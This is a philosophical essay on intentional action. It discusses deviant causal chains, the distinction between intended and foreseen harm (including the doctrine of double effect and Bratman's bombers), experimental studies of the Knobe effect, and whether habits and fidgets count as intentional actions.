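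In a similar example from Roderick Chisholm, a nephew means to kill his uncle for the inheritance. The idea agitates him so much that he drives too fast and accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Unlike the climber, the nephew is doing something intentionally, namely driving, so by Davidson's formula killing his uncle is his action, though not an intentional one. The example also shows that a person can want a harm and cause it without causing it intentionally, even when the want is among the causes.

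Philosophers call these deviant causal chains. One repair is to require that events roughly follow the agent's plan. This deals with the nephew, who did not plan to run over a stranger, and with Davidson's example, borrowed from Daniel Bennett, of a gunman who misses his victim by a mile but stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The repair still needs an account of how closely events must match the plan, since a bullet aimed at the heart that kills by hitting a lung should presumably count as close enough.

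Comparing what happened with the agent's plan does not help with the climber. Pears explains why in *The Appropriate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, using the example of a resentful servant who wants to smash a vase and becomes so nervous about it that he drops it. A gunman's plan can specify that a bullet will kill the victim, so we can tell that events departed from the plan if a loud noise causes a fatal heart attack instead. But people who move their hands have no plan for the steps inside their bodies that produce the movement, so nervousness cannot depart from it. Saying that they intend whatever inner steps will lead to the movement does not solve the problem, because nervousness can be one of those steps.

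Other repairs concern the link between mind and movement. Alfred Mele requires an intention to be the proximate, or direct, cause of the action. The climber fails this test because he never formed an intention to let go. But suppose he decides to let go a minute from now, and the decision horrifies him so much that his hand opens at once. Mele can say that the horror comes between the intention and the movement. Nerve signals also come between them in every normal action, however, so he needs a way to tell which intermediate steps matter.

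Harry Frankfurt thinks an agent guides a movement while it is happening, so it is a mistake to look only at what comes before it. A related proposal requires the movement to be sensitive to the agent's information. Someone letting go on purpose would open their hand differently if the rope were sticky, or stop if they noticed that the rope was latched to their own hips. The unnerved climber would do neither. This seems the most promising treatment of his case, because it identifies something he loses when he is unnerved. But the body also corrects many movements that the person does not make, such as the adjustments that keep them breathing, so the theory still needs an account of when guidance belongs to the agent. More recent proposals draw on the psychology of attention and motor control to provide one.

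Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Some argue that none is possible, and others that rival theories have parallel problems. This is mainly a problem for the causal explanation of "intentionally", since the formula can be combined with a different explanation or with none. But without an explanation, the formula helps little with things like the controller, where we do not already know whether anything is intentional.

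### How far the accordion stretches

Davidson says we can keep adding consequences to the description of an action without any clear limit. Suppose one of the poisoned householders leaves an estate to a reckless heir, whose mismanagement ruins the village twenty years later. If the pumping caused the ruin, the man at the pump ruined the village, even though he knew nothing about the poison or the heir.

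On Bratman's reading, Feinberg's version of the accordion effect applies only where there is a suitable verb, such as "kill" for causing a death. It would not cover a driver who runs a stop light and causes an accident, because English has no verb for causing an accident. Bratman finds this restriction artificial, and it would be strange if what people do depended on gaps in English vocabulary. Fockner suggests, more charitably, that Feinberg wanted to show that sentences such as "Peter killed Paul" contain a hidden claim about causes. "Peter caused Paul's death" makes that claim openly, so Feinberg had nothing to uncover there. If Fockner is right, Feinberg never meant the requirement of a verb as a limit on agency.

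Other people's choices are a more plausible limit. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones has not shot Clifford, and Davidson allows that we may or may not say that Jones killed him. When one person causes another to commit a crime voluntarily, the common law generally holds the first person liable as an accomplice, not as the one who committed the crime. Davidson could accept such a limit by saying that causation sometimes does not pass through a voluntary act, so Jones did not cause the death. But suppose Jones bribed Smith. If the bribe caused the shooting and the shooting caused the death, it is hard to see a reason to deny that the bribe caused the death, apart from our wish to blame Smith. The limit would also not exclude remote harms that reach their victims through accidents or the weather.

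A defender of the formula can instead accept that people are the agents of very remote harms and deny that this makes them responsible. Davidson's account allows this, because on his view a consequence gives us a new way to describe the old action and never adds another action. The drawback is that "he did it" then tells us very little about who is to blame for remote harms, which must depend mostly on foresight and care. The formula also gives a lopsided result, since the officer thrown by the wave is not the agent of a sinking that follows within minutes, but the man at the pump may be the agent of a village's ruin twenty years after he went home.

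## Harm that is foreseen but not intended

The man who pumps for his pay knows that the water will poison the household. By Davidson's formula, the poisoning is his action whether or not he knows about the poison. Philosophers disagree about what his knowledge adds. If it means that he intends the poisoning, he is much closer to the murderer than to the man who does not know the water is poisoned.

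### Sidgwick's definition and Anscombe's attack

Jeremy Bentham counted foreseen results as intentional, but distinguished two ways a result could be so. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he called a consequence "directly" intentional if the prospect of producing it helped move the person to act. It was "obliquely" intentional if the person thought it likely but was not moved by the prospect. His example is William II of England, who died after Sir Walter Tyrrel shot him during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel shot at a stag after seeing that he was as likely to kill the king, then on Bentham's view he killed the king intentionally, but only obliquely. If he saw no danger to the king, he killed him unintentionally.

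In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed using "intention" for all the consequences that a person foresees as certain or probable. He admitted that people usually use the word to mean desired consequences, but he recommended the broader definition for exact moral and legal discussion because we cannot escape responsibility for a bad result we foresaw by pleading that we did not want it. He used "motive" for what the person wants. A man who commits perjury to save his father therefore has a good motive and a bad intention.

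In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Anscombe called this definition obviously incorrect, but she mainly objected to the moral claim behind it, that people are as responsible for what they foresee as for what they intend. She imagined a man who has a duty to support a child. He must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, where he can no longer support the child. If Sidgwick is right, going to prison would make him as responsible for the child's loss as cutting off the money on purpose. He therefore has to weigh that loss against the disgraceful act, and he may well decide to do the disgraceful thing. Anscombe coined the word "consequentialism" for the kind of moral philosophy she thought this claim led to. She also objected that people could then excuse themselves from the actual results of a disgraceful act by showing that they had not foreseen them.

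Cavanaugh (2015), in *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*, connects this attack to Anscombe's belief that some acts, such as intentionally killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences. He uses Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a visitor to a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one. If Jim murders everyone whose death he foresees, he commits murder whether he accepts or refuses, so he cannot obey the prohibition. Anscombe answers that Jim does not commit murder by refusing, because the deaths are neither his aim nor his means.

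This gives people who believe in absolute prohibitions a good reason to distinguish intention from foresight, but it will not persuade anyone else. Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, also argues that Anscombe misunderstood the history of utilitarianism. Still, Sidgwick's reason does not support his definition. People can be responsible for results they never thought of, as Anscombe's speeding driver would be if he killed someone, so responsibility does not imply intention. We can hold the man at the pump fully responsible for the deaths and still deny that he intended them.

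### Bratman's bombers

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) offers an account of what intending a result involves beyond foreseeing it. He begins with two bombers, in a passage reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children inside to terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that this will kill the children in the school next door. He has worried a lot about their deaths and has decided that destroying the plant outweighs them, but he does not seem to intend them.

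Bratman explains the difference by the role of intentions in planning. Someone who intends an end has to work out how to achieve it. Terror Bomber has to find a way to kill the children, which may involve choosing an hour when the school is full. Strategic Bomber has to work out how to destroy the plant, but not how to kill the children.

An intention also rules out conflicting plans. Suppose each bomber considers a troop movement that would help the war effort but would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber has to reject the movement or give up his plan, because his plan requires the children to be there. Strategic Bomber can order the movement and still bomb the plant.

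Finally, an intention guides effort. If both bombers learn that the children have moved to another building, Terror Bomber will change his target to follow them, but Strategic Bomber will not.

By these tests, the man who pumps for his pay does not intend the poisoning. He does not have to work out how to get the poison into the house. If the household goes away for the week, his plans do not change as long as he is still paid. If the poison runs out, he will not add more. A man who pumps in order to kill would have to deal with all of these things. The tests also give some substance to Anscombe's view that a man cannot change what he intends by saying something to himself, because they concern how he would plan and act.

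### Does the difference matter morally?

Bratman focused mainly on the psychology and left the moral question open. Jonathan Bennett pursued that question in his 1980 lectures "Morality and Consequences", published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. He tried to distinguish between a similar pair of bombers by asking whether each would have been less likely to go ahead if they had believed that no civilians would die.

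Whether the terror bomber and the tactical bomber would still go ahead if they believed no civilians would die depends on which of their other beliefs we change. If we change nothing else, both go ahead, because the terror bomber still believes that his raid will damage morale. If we change everything they would infer from the absence of deaths, both call off their raids. The tactical bomber believes that destroying the factory is bound to kill civilians, so he would infer that the factory will survive. The terror bomber stops and the tactical bomber goes ahead only if we change their beliefs about the effects of the deaths but not about their causes. Computer scientists have since developed similar formal tests.

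Bennett concluded that the difference in intention is real, but he could not see why it should matter morally. Like the terror bomber, the tactical bomber would be glad to hear that many civilians had died, because it would be evidence that his bombs had hit the factory. Each would rather achieve his goal, whether destroying the factory or damaging morale, without killing anyone.

Bennett considered a more persuasive reason for treating the terror bomber and the tactical bomber differently. Suppose you are the only civilian at risk, and you climb out of the rubble alive. The tactical bomber may be pleased, but the terror bomber has a reason to drop another bomb. Bennett replied that both men use all their skill to follow a path that leads to your death, and each follows it as long as he has a reason to. He also pointed out that if your death is certain, neither man needs to adjust his plans.

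The reply works when death is certain, but people are rarely certain of the harm they foresee. When death is uncertain, someone who will keep trying until you are dead is more dangerous to you than someone who won't. This is a reason to fear the terror bomber more, but it does not show that his raid is more wrong when both raids kill the same people.

In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci doubts that the comparison isolates intention. If both bombers have the same beliefs about what will weaken the enemy, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill children. We may judge him more harshly because of that unjustified choice.

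### Harman's sniper

Someone may do a thing intentionally without intending to do it. In "Practical Reasoning" (1976), Gilbert Harman describes a sniper who shoots at a soldier, knowing that the noise will alert the enemy to his presence. The sniper does not intend to alert them and would presumably use a silencer if he had one. But Harman thinks he alerts them intentionally, because he knows he will and decides that the shot is worth it.

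Bratman also allows that people sometimes bring about side effects intentionally without intending them. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser argued in 1994 that such acts are neither intentional nor unintentional. "Intentionally" suggests that the sniper was trying to alert the enemy, and "unintentionally" suggests that he did it by accident or without realising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts some cases in which someone achieves a goal more by luck than by skill in the same category. It also notes that the category is compatible with the standard conception of action. The sniper alerts the enemy by firing, and he fires intentionally.

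On this view, the man who pumps for his pay poisons the household neither intentionally nor unintentionally. On Harman's view, he may poison them intentionally if he has considered their deaths and decided that his wages are worth it. On both views, he knows about the poisoning, does not aim at it and goes ahead anyway. The views differ on when the word "intentionally" applies, which matters when a law or moral rule uses the word.

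### Double effect

The distinction between intending and foreseeing a harm is central to the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Aquinas held that people may defend themselves with force that kills an attacker, as long as they intend to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. Later writers turned this into a general rule about acts with a good effect and a bad one. In a version from 1949 by Joseph Mangan, such an act is permissible if it meets four conditions:

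1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The encyclopedia adds that agents should try to minimise the harm they foresee. It credits Michael Walzer with showing that this can require them to accept extra risk or give up some of the benefit.

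Strategic Bomber may meet all these conditions if the plant is important enough and he has no safer way to destroy it. Terror Bomber fails the second and third, because the children's deaths are his means of weakening the enemy. Anscombe's original man at the pump also fails them, because he poisons the party chiefs to bring about a better government.

Working a pump is harmless in itself, and the man who pumps for his pay does not intend the deaths. He would earn the same money if nobody died. But his wages are nowhere near a serious enough reason for letting a household die, and he does nothing to warn them, so under the doctrine he still acts wrongly. The doctrine does not permit every harm that is only a side effect, though people sometimes misread it that way. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a doctor treating kidney stones may not use a potentially lethal dose of opiates just because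 the aim is to relieve pain.

### The closeness problem

To apply the doctrine, we have to say what an agent's means are, but agents can describe their means so narrowly that they leave out the harm. Suppose a surgeon crushes the skull of an unborn child to save a woman in labour. Many Catholic moralists condemn this operation, saying that the surgeon intends the child's death, but would allow a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, although this also kills the child. Yet the surgeon who crushes the skull only needs it to be smaller, and could say that the child's death is a foreseen side effect.

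Bennett showed that, by this reasoning, even the terror bomber seems not to intend to kill anyone. He started with a politician who wants to break up a trade union for a month so that it cannot call a strike in December. The politician knows that the union will never recover, but it seems acceptable to describe only the month's disruption as intended. Similarly, the terror bomber only needs his victims' bodies to be "inoperative" for long enough that people believe they are dead and the war ends sooner. He knows they will stay dead, but this contributes nothing to his plan.

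The same argument applies to Anscombe's original man at the pump. He needs the party chiefs out of the way only until better people have taken over, so he could claim that their deaths are a side effect. The problem extends beyond the doctrine of double effect, because if unintended harm is harm that the agent wants neither as an end nor as a means, most murders for profit or power would involve only unintended harm.

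Philippa Foot suggested that moralists might say the child's death is "too close" to crushing its skull for the surgeon to intend one without the other. She saw that it would be hard to say how close the two must be for this to hold. Bennett objected that nobody had explained what closeness meant or why it should matter morally.

Charles Fried tried to avoid relying on closeness by saying that crushing or stabbing people just is harming them. But as Bennett pointed out, even if the crushing and the killing are one act, a person can intend that act under one description and not under another. A man may intend to pull a trigger without intending to kill his wife, even if pulling the trigger is killing her. William FitzPatrick made the related proposal that crushing the skull constitutes the death, so a surgeon who intends the crushing also intends the death. Pruss (2020) rejects this for a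 similar reason, which is that we can intend something without intending whatever it constitutes.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revised the doctrine of double effect so that it applies whenever an agent means to affect or involve someone for a purpose and harms them by doing so, even if the agent does not intend the harm itself. The surgeon means to do something to the child's head, and the terror bomber means to do something to the civilians, so neither can avoid the doctrine's objection by saying that death was not strictly necessary. Quinn thought such acts were harder to justify because the agent treats the victims as available for the agent's own purposes.

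Quinn's version deals with most of Bennett's examples. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though, it cannot explain why people may kill in self-defence, because those who do so also involve the attacker in their plans. Pruss thinks the original problem returns as well. Cavers who blow up a fat man blocking their way out could say that they meant only to disperse a cloud of molecules, not to do anything to the man. Quinn's defenders can reply that the molecules make up the man's body, but Pruss points out that if this reply worked, FitzPatrick's would have worked too, and no one would have needed Quinn's version to deal with the surgeon.

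Other philosophers reject the search for a criterion of closeness. Joshua Stuchlik argues in *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021) that the problem of closeness is exaggerated and that the doctrine does not need such a criterion. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, argues that our shared understanding of what counts as a given act determines what we intend. On this view, a man who puts lethal poison in someone's water to get them out of the way intends to kill them, because people understand such an act as killing. He can't change this by thinking of the act as making a body inoperative.

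Chappell's approach seems the most promising for the man at the pump, and it fits Anscombe's view that intentions are not private inner acts. It helps less with the surgeon, because people disagree about what that operation is. It also risks being circular, because if people decide what someone intended partly by asking whether the act was wrong, the intention cannot then explain why it was wrong.

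### The chairman and the environment

Experiments suggest that moral judgements affect how people use the word "intentionally". In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the harm and only wants to maximise profit. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help", and the environment benefits.

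When Knobe asked whether the chairman had intentionally harmed the environment, 82% of participants said yes. In the version in which the environment benefited, only 23% said that he had intentionally helped it.

Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad to the top of a hill and says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. In the harm version, he knows he is sending them into the enemy's line of fire, and 77% said he put them there intentionally. In the help version, he knows he is moving them out of the line of fire, and 30% said he did this intentionally. Across both experiments, blame averaged 4.8 out of 6 in the harm stories, and praise averaged 1.4 in the help stories. People who gave more blame or praise were more likely to say the agent had acted intentionally.

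Knobe's samples were small, but larger studies have found the same pattern. In *Many labs 2* (2018), Klein, Vianello and colleagues tried to replicate 28 psychological findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28, including Knobe's, produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (2026), Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder gave a German version of the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm version, 90.5% said the chairman had acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help version.

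The effect may still depend on the story or the population. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh gave each of 416 Iranian students one of sixteen stories and did not find the effect. Only 26 students read each story, but a difference as large as Knobe's should have been visible even in groups that small.

### Explaining the difference

Knobe came to think that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. Others, including Thomas Nadelhoffer and Mark Alicke, argue that people are making a mistake because the urge to blame the chairman distorts their judgement of what he did intentionally.

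Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argue that people's answers reflect what they are trying to communicate. Saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally might suggest that he isn't to blame, so people avoid saying it. Adams and Steadman question what Knobe's findings about the use of the word "intentionally" reveal about the concept. As Knobe notes in a reply, they do not dispute the findings themselves.

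Edouard Machery gives an explanation that does not depend on morality in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008). He suggests that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts to make a profit, and that they think people incur such costs intentionally. In one of his examples, a man orders a large smoothie and is told either that it now costs a dollar more or that it comes with a free souvenir cup. He doesn't care in either case. People are much readier to say that he intentionally paid the extra dollar than that he intentionally got the cup. The explanation also fits Harman's sniper, who accepts the cost of alerting the enemy. It fits the chairman less well, because he doesn't care about the environment and so the harm is no cost to him. Machery has to assume that people still count it as one.

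Richard Holton's 2010 explanation avoids this difficulty. He argues that a person who knowingly violates a norm violates it intentionally, but that a person complies with a norm intentionally only if it guides them. The chairman knowingly violates a norm against harming the environment. In the help version, he does what the norm requires, but only because it is profitable.

In 2010, James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter reported that people are also more willing to say that the chairman *knew* he would harm the environment than that he knew he would help it, although the vice-president tells him about the effect equally clearly in both versions. Explanations that apply only to intentional action therefore account for only part of the pattern.

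Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that a single explanation will cover everyone. Some people in their sample did not show the effect, and its strength varied with gender, migration background and whether people held managerial jobs, but not with personality.

None of this shows that the chairman intended to harm the environment. Both chairmen have the same aim and are indifferent to everything else. By Bratman's tests, neither intends any effect on the environment, because neither would change his plans to bring it about. Knobe asked whether the chairman acted intentionally, and in follow-up studies, people tended to deny that causing the harm was the agent's intention. The surveys also cannot establish that people use "intentionally" correctly, and Knobe says that ordinary language is not the final authority.

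Most people would probably say that the man who pumps for his pay poisons the household intentionally. If the water contained a medicine and he cared just as little, they would probably say that he did not cure the household intentionally. His plans would be the same in both cases, so the different answers would be poor evidence that his intentions differ.

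## Habits, reflexes and other actions done with no intention

The murderer, the man who pumps for his pay and the man who knows nothing of the poison all intend to pump, but the man in variant 5 has promised to leave the pump alone today and intends to keep his promise. He crosses the yard to fetch a ladder, thinking about something else, passes the pump at the hour he usually works it each morning, and starts pumping out of habit. He notices after a few minutes and stops, but poisoned water has already reached the house.

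Davidson and Goldman both trace unintended harm back to something the agent did intentionally. In this case there may be nothing to trace it back to. Critics of the standard conception use such cases in a short argument:

1. Certain habits, fidgets and outbursts are things a person does, not things that happen to them.
2. Some of these are intentional under no description.
3. So not every action is, or derives from, an intentional action.

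### Tongues, fidgets and mannerisms

The smallest examples are movements that O'Shaughnessy's *The Will* (2008, first published in 1980) calls sub-intentional. People move their tongues around in their mouths all day without noticing. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, describes finding himself probing a gap in his teeth several times a day. He is usually unaware of the movement and sees no point in it, but he can also choose to move his tongue intentionally, which he cannot do with his heart. O'Shaughnessy could count sub-intentional movements as actions because he thought that physical action involves trying, and that trying is distinct from intending.

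Helen Steward used these examples in 2009 to argue that philosophers have over-mentalised agency. When someone jiggles a foot or twists a ring without noticing, no belief or intention seems to explain the movement. But it differs from a twitch because the person can stop as soon as anyone mentions it.

Being able to stop a movement can't be enough to make it an action. People can hold their breath for a while, but few of us would say that someone absorbed in a book performs an action with every breath. It would help the critic's case to add that the person, and not just some system in the body, produces the foot-jiggling, but that is what the critic needed to establish.

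Harry Frankfurt placed idle finger-drumming between actions and mere happenings. The drummer is "only being active", a phrase Hornett (2021) quotes in *Familiar Paths*. A defender of the standard conception could adopt this view and keep the word "action" for what people do intentionally. But they would then have to accept most of what Steward wanted, since they would be admitting a kind of activity that belongs to the agent and involves no intention.

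The other way to resist is to find an intention behind the movement. Someone who shifts in her chair may not know that she is moving her weight to her left hip, but she may be intentionally making herself comfortable. Her being unaware of the movement under the obvious description therefore doesn't show that it is intentional under *no* description. Hornett (2024), in *Are there subintentional actions?*, argues that the main argument for such actions has a structural fault, and that one of the main reasons for calling the movements actions undermines the claim that they are sub-intentional. Such a conflict could arise because the more control a person has over a fidget, the more it resembles the things people do intentionally.

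In 1995, David Chan used mannerisms and habits as examples of non-intentional action, which he distinguished from both intentional and unintentional action. He connects both of those with acting for a reason. A person who misreads a sign does so unintentionally, but in the course of reading it for a reason. A lecturer who tugs at her ear while she talks is not tugging it in the course of acting for a reason, since the tugging is no part of giving the lecture. Chan's test is useful because an observer can often tell how a movement relates to what else the person is doing without knowing what the person was aware of.

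Reflexes are a poor example for the critic. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the patient can't directly prevent the kick or change its course. *Automatic Actions* (Lumer, 2017) therefore excludes reflexes from automatic behaviour, which it limits to kinds of behaviour that people can in principle control voluntarily. Bianchi explains in *On Action and Integration* that even Hyman's theory of human action, which makes no appeal to intention, counts as action only what results from a person's cognitive and motor systems working together.

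### Acts from emotion

In 1991, Rosalind Hursthouse described actions she called "arational". *Emotional Actions Without Goals* lists typical examples, such as kicking a door that won't shut, gouging the eyes out of a hated person's portrait, or rolling around in a dead spouse's clothes. Hursthouse thought that people do these things intentionally but not for a reason, because they aren't trying to achieve anything by them. They act only because they are in the grip of an emotion, and this explains the action as well as anything could.

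She was arguing against the view that a desire and a suitable belief explain every intentional action. The man with the portrait presumably wants to hurt his enemy, but he doesn't believe that damaging a picture will do it. In *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, Scarantino and Nielsen describe making sense of such actions as a central challenge for the philosophy of emotion. One reply is that people have at least an inkling that expressing an emotion will do them good, and act for that reason. Another draws on Davidson's remark that sometimes a person's only reason for doing something is that they wanted to.

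Hursthouse's cases threaten the connection between intention and reasons. Whichever side is right, they do not show that there are non-intentional actions, because she takes them all to be intentional. Davidson's formula still applies to a man who kicks a door in anger and breaks the fingers of someone behind it, because he kicked the door intentionally and injured the person unintentionally. Chan thought his account had the advantage of not needing intentional actions done for no reason at all.

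### Carruthers on the illusion of intentionality

Peter Carruthers thinks the exceptions to the usual belief-desire model of action go beyond marginal cases such as fidgets and include a large part of everyday life. In *Explaining our Actions* (2025), he argues that habitual actions and fast skilled ones do not fit the model, and in *Which actions?* he adds actions that emotions cause directly. He says none of these actions result from a decision or are done for reasons.

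In *Illusions of Intentionality*, Carruthers (2025) imagines someone who makes coffee first thing every morning. She once ground the beans because she wanted coffee and knew that the beans had to be ground. Now, walking into the kitchen sets off the whole sequence. If someone asks why she is grinding beans, she will mention the desire and the belief, but according to Carruthers, she had no goal of making coffee in mind, even unconsciously. He thinks people fail to notice this because the mental faculty they use to interpret one another works automatically, and they apply it to themselves as well. They discover the habit only when it misfires, as when someone goes into the bathroom on a gloomy afternoon to get nail scissors, switches on the light and ends up brushing his teeth.

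Carruthers illustrates emotion with a hiker who turns and runs when a bear appears. He thinks an unconscious appraisal of danger produces an urge to move, and the body carries out the urge unless something inhibits it. Afterwards the hiker says, "I really wanted to get away." Carruthers thinks this is false, and that running wasn't directed at a goal. This goes further than Hursthouse, who would deny that the door-kicker has a reason but accept that he kicks the door intentionally. Carruthers's view is also more plausible for the hiker's first step than for the next hundred metres, when the hiker presumably steers between trees and checks whether the bear is following.

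### What the timings show

Carruthers's most precise evidence comes from tennis. A good first serve in the men's game often exceeds 125 miles an hour. At that speed, the ball would take about half a second to travel the 90 feet to a receiver standing 12 feet behind the baseline. Carruthers says a visual stimulus takes almost as long to reach consciousness. A separate, faster visual system guides the stroke, so most of the return is over before the player consciously sees how the ball is moving. Yet the player will say that he saw heavy topspin coming to his backhand and decided to hit across the court.

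The half-second is a little too short, because the ball slows in the air and when it bounces. Lumer cites estimates of 300 to 500 milliseconds for conscious perception, which might leave some time at the end of the stroke. But the player must start moving well before that, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Lumer reports similar evidence from sprinters, who start to run 50 to 100 milliseconds after the gun. The lower figures are surprising, since athletics officials treat a start within 100 milliseconds as a false one. But even a slow start comes too early for a sprinter to have consciously heard the gun first. In a laboratory version, experimenters told people to press a button as soon as they saw a signal. They then flashed a black disc so briefly before a ring that people reported seeing only the ring. However long the experimenters delayed the ring, people pressed the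 button about 160 to 165 milliseconds after the disc, so they were responding to the disc without consciously seeing it.

All of this is good evidence against the view that a person acts by consciously perceiving something, deciding what to do about it and then moving, but it is weak evidence that the person had no intention. The sprinter intended to run when the gun went off, and the people in the laboratory intended to press the button at the signal. They formed these intentions in advance, which is why they could respond so fast. The tennis player may be wrong about when he chose his backhand, but his stroke was intentional as an attempt to return the serve.

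An example from Lumer makes it hard to deny that an action can be intentional without a conscious decision immediately before it. A mafioso has planted a bomb under a road and can see only a narrow strip of it. An accomplice tells him that his enemy's car is coming, so he waits with the remote control and presses the button as fast as he can when a car appears. He makes no conscious decision between seeing the car and pressing the button. If the lack of such a decision were enough to make an action non-intentional, he could say that he had not killed his enemy intentionally.

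The coffee example is harder for the defence, because the person may form no intention that morning. Slips are part of the evidence, and psychologists have found much more like this. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, mention a runner who reaches for her shoes at nine o'clock although she injured her knee the day before. They also retell a story about Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away in perfect formation. Lumer adds that the brain stores such routines in the basal ganglia, whereas actions directed at a current goal often involve the prefrontal cortex.

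A slip shows that a habit can run without the goal it used to serve, but not that the goal is missing when no slip occurs. Carruthers has to assume that the same process produces the brushing on a gloomy afternoon and at bedtime. That is reasonable for what starts the brushing, but something else may keep it going. The woman making coffee would presumably stop if she remembered that she had given it up. Carruthers can answer that her goals take over only when something interrupts the routine. I-centred reports can't settle this either, since people's unreliable explanations are weaker evidence for a goal, which doesn't show that there was no goal.

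### Standing intentions and motor routines

Lumer accepts that most of what people do is automatic, but he thinks that most of it is still intentional. The intention may be a general one formed long ago. A fare dodger who evades the ticket barriers without thinking is carrying out a policy he once adopted, and he can't excuse himself by saying that he formed no intention to cheat today. Lumer examines several mechanisms behind automatic behaviour and concludes that all except naturally acquired habits produce intentional actions. He doesn't count behaviour that comes from habits of this kind as action in the strict sense, though he thinks people can be responsible for it.

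An intention does not have to be conscious while the person acts. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), Markus Schlosser argued in 2019 that an intention can guide an action as long as the person could become conscious of it and has formed a relevant conscious intention at some point. An intention also need not come from a decision, a point that *Free will debates* credits to Alfred Mele. *Habit and Intention* (Douskos, 2017) examines a reply in which Randolph Clarke uses intentions of this sort to argue that the causal theory covers routines such as getting dressed.

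A person can intend an action without intending each movement in it. In *The Will*, Carruthers treats an intention as a high-level motor plan. Once active, it suppresses competing plans, and more detailed choices follow at each level below it. A man who intends to pump therefore needs no further intention for each bend of his elbow, and his pumping can be intentional even if a fast, unconscious system controls the elbow.

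Kalis and Ometto object that causal theorists have little justification for assuming unconscious intentions in exactly the cases where their theory needs them. They also see a conflict with the usual answers to the problem of deviant causal chains. To explain why Davidson's climber does not drop his companion intentionally, causal theorists tend to say that his desire and belief did not cause the drop through practical reasoning. But habits don't work through practical reasoning either. Theorists who rely instead on guidance during the movement avoid this problem, because they can still distinguish the climber, whose hand simply opens, from the coffee-maker, who measures out the beans.

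Douskos objects that intentions, conscious or not, leave something about habit unexplained. He agrees that most habitual acts are intentional. For example, John goes for a beer after work every day for reasons he knows. But a habit can also make someone do something that serves none of their purposes, and then only the habit explains the act.

A past intention can make a present movement an action only if it is still guiding that movement. A defender of the standard conception therefore can't use the word "derives" in it to count a habitual act as an action merely because the act derives from the intentional acts that formed the habit. Some pianists, after years of intensive practice, develop a condition in which their fingers curl up involuntarily when they play. The curling derives from thousands of intentional acts, but it isn't something the pianist does.

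### Habits that involve a choice

Some actions done out of habit are plainly intentional. Owens describes Chris, who arrives at a beach and finds that nearly everyone is naked. He has never undressed in public, thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on. He sees no advantage in keeping them on and does not weigh up the options. Similarly, Sarah tells an author at a party that she had reservations about a chapter of his book, because she is in the habit of telling the truth.

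Owens uses these cases against philosophers who think that people acting intentionally must see something good in what they are doing. He distinguishes habits like Sarah's, which she acquired by choosing to tell the truth, from automatic routines like probing a gap in one's teeth, which he regards as non-intentional. Kalis and Ometto likewise claim only that a substantial part of habitual behaviour is intentional. In his thesis, Hornett argues that people who act from habit have a reason, which is that the action is familiar. That could well be true of Chris, but it is less convincing for the man at the pump, who would be more likely to say "I wasn't thinking" than that pumping was familiar.

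### The wrong turn and the pump

Douskos mentions a driver who sets off to visit a friend but absent-mindedly follows her usual route to work. Suppose she hits a cyclist as she makes the habitual left turn. The critic will say that she turned left, since she slowed down and steered round the corner, but that she did not intend to, since she meant to go straight on. On this view, the turn was a non-intentional action, and she injured the cyclist by it.

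The defender can reasonably answer that the driver was driving intentionally, and that taking the wrong road is still driving, just as misreading a sign is still reading. Her turn also passes Chan's test, since she made it in the course of driving somewhere for a reason. The standard conception can therefore accommodate both turning left and hitting the cyclist as unintentional actions of the ordinary kind. *Inhibited Intentionality* suggests that some accounts would have to say that a route followed without attention merely happens to the driver. Saying this of her turn would treat her like a driver whose steering had failed.

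The defender cannot give the same answer about the man at the pump, because he is crossing the yard to fetch a ladder and pumping is not a way of fetching one. His pumping could be intentional only if he has an intention to pump. As I have described him, if someone asked what he was doing, he would say that he hadn't realised he was pumping, which is how people refuse Anscombe's question "Why?", and he would stop without being reminded of his promise. If he had instead forgotten the promise and reverted to a standing intention to pump every morning, he would say that he was pumping and carry on until someone reminded him.

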